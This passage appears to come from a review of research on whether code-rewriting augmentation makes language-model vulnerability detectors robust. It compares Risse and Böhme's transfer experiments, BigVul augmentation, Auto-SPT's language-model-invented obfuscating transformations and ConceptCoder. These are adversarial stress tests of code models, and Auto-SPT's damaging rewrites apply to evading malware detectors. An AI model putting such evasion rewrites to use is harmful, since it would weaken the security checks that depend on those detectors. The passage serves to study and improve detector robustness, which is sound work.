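SemRep matched o4-mini on both the original and perturbed tasks, but this is poor evidence about the effect of size because OpenAI hasn't said how large o4-mini is, and the SemRep model has 32 billion parameters, which isn't small. When Li, Song and colleagues applied the method to a 7B model, it solved 32.4% of the original tasks, compared with 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 7B model still scored far below o4-mini, and they didn't report its results on the perturbed tasks.

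### When the test uses a different rewrite

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse and Böhme, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against relying on transformed data. Risse and Böhme suspected that augmentation might only teach a model to handle the particular transformations in its training data, and designed an algorithm to test this.

The algorithm first trains a detector on ordinary functions and measures its score on ordinary test functions. It then applies one transformation, such as adding a comment, to the test functions and measures the score again. Next, it applies the same transformation to the training functions, trains a new detector on them and tests it on the transformed test functions. Finally, it tests the new detector on functions changed by each of the other transformations. It repeats these steps for every transformation.

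Risse and Böhme used 11 transformations, including renamed parameters, reordered parameters, unused code and extra white space. They fine-tuned six small models, among them CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on two datasets. Compared with training and testing on ordinary functions, the average changes in score were:

| Training functions | Test functions | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
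| Ordinary | Rewritten | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Rewritten | Rewritten in the same way | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Rewritten | Rewritten in a different way | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

When the rewrites used in training and testing matched, retraining restored an average of 69.0% of the lost score on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. When they differed, the loss was 30.2% larger on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker than with no augmentation.

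The 77.5% makes the harm look bigger than it was, because it is an average of the six models' percentages and some models had lost very little to begin with. For example, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The average loss across the models grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points, or about 37%. On this dataset, two of the six models lost slightly less after training on a different rewrite.

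The design is also harsher than normal augmentation because the algorithm transforms every training function, whereas CodeFort left most of its examples unperturbed. The new detector never sees ordinary code in training and isn't tested on it, so some of the extra loss may come from the detector doing worse in general rather than from particular difficulty with the new rewrite.

In a further experiment on CodeXGLUE, Risse and Böhme applied a random transformation from a mixed set to each training function, then tested the detectors on a type they had left out. This variety restored part of the lost accuracy. Some transformations in the set were similar, such as different ways of adding comments, so the left-out type wasn't always entirely new. Still, the result fits the coverage explanation of brittleness.

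Qi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation*, report a much more positive result. They kept the 188,636 functions in BigVul and added 3.2 million transformed copies, using seven rules based on how programmers vary their code. Accuracy rose by up to 10.1% and F1 by up to 23.6%. These gains are in finding vulnerabilities, so they don't contradict the finding that robustness to one rewrite may not extend to another. The added copies also repeat BigVul's many wrong labels.

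A model trained on many hand-written transformations may still encounter more unusual ones. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent 20 new transformations and write the programs that apply them, then searched for damaging combinations. On a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (different), a fine-tuned CodeBERT clone detector scored pairs of original and rewritten programs at 0.947 on average, compared with 0.243 for earlier transformations. The new rewrites look more like deliberate obfuscation than normal programming, so the result matters most for tasks like malware detection. Hooda and colleagues also found that training on the rewrites could make detectors more robust.

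A vulnerability detector also has to notice when an edit removes the flaw. Risse and Böhme paired about 13,000 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. Detectors trained on ordinary data averaged 65.7% accuracy on the ordinary test but only 43.4% on the pairs, which is worse than guessing. Training on pairs improved accuracy on the pairs to 59.8% but reduced it on the ordinary test to 55.9%, making the detectors worse at their original task. A manual check confirmed a flaw in only 68 of 100 functions labelled vulnerable, so some labels were wrong.

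Comparisons with newer large models mostly use unperturbed code. *ConceptCoder* (Rahman, Tong and Le, 2026) trained models to label what each statement does, such as allocating memory or checking a bound, before judging the whole function. Its best 7B model reached an F1 score of 74.8 on four types of vulnerability, compared with 46.6 for GPT-5.2 and 48.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, both prompted. These scores don't show which model would keep more of its correct answers after the code is rewritten. A fair test would train the small model on many kinds of rewrite, then test both it and a current large model on several other kinds.
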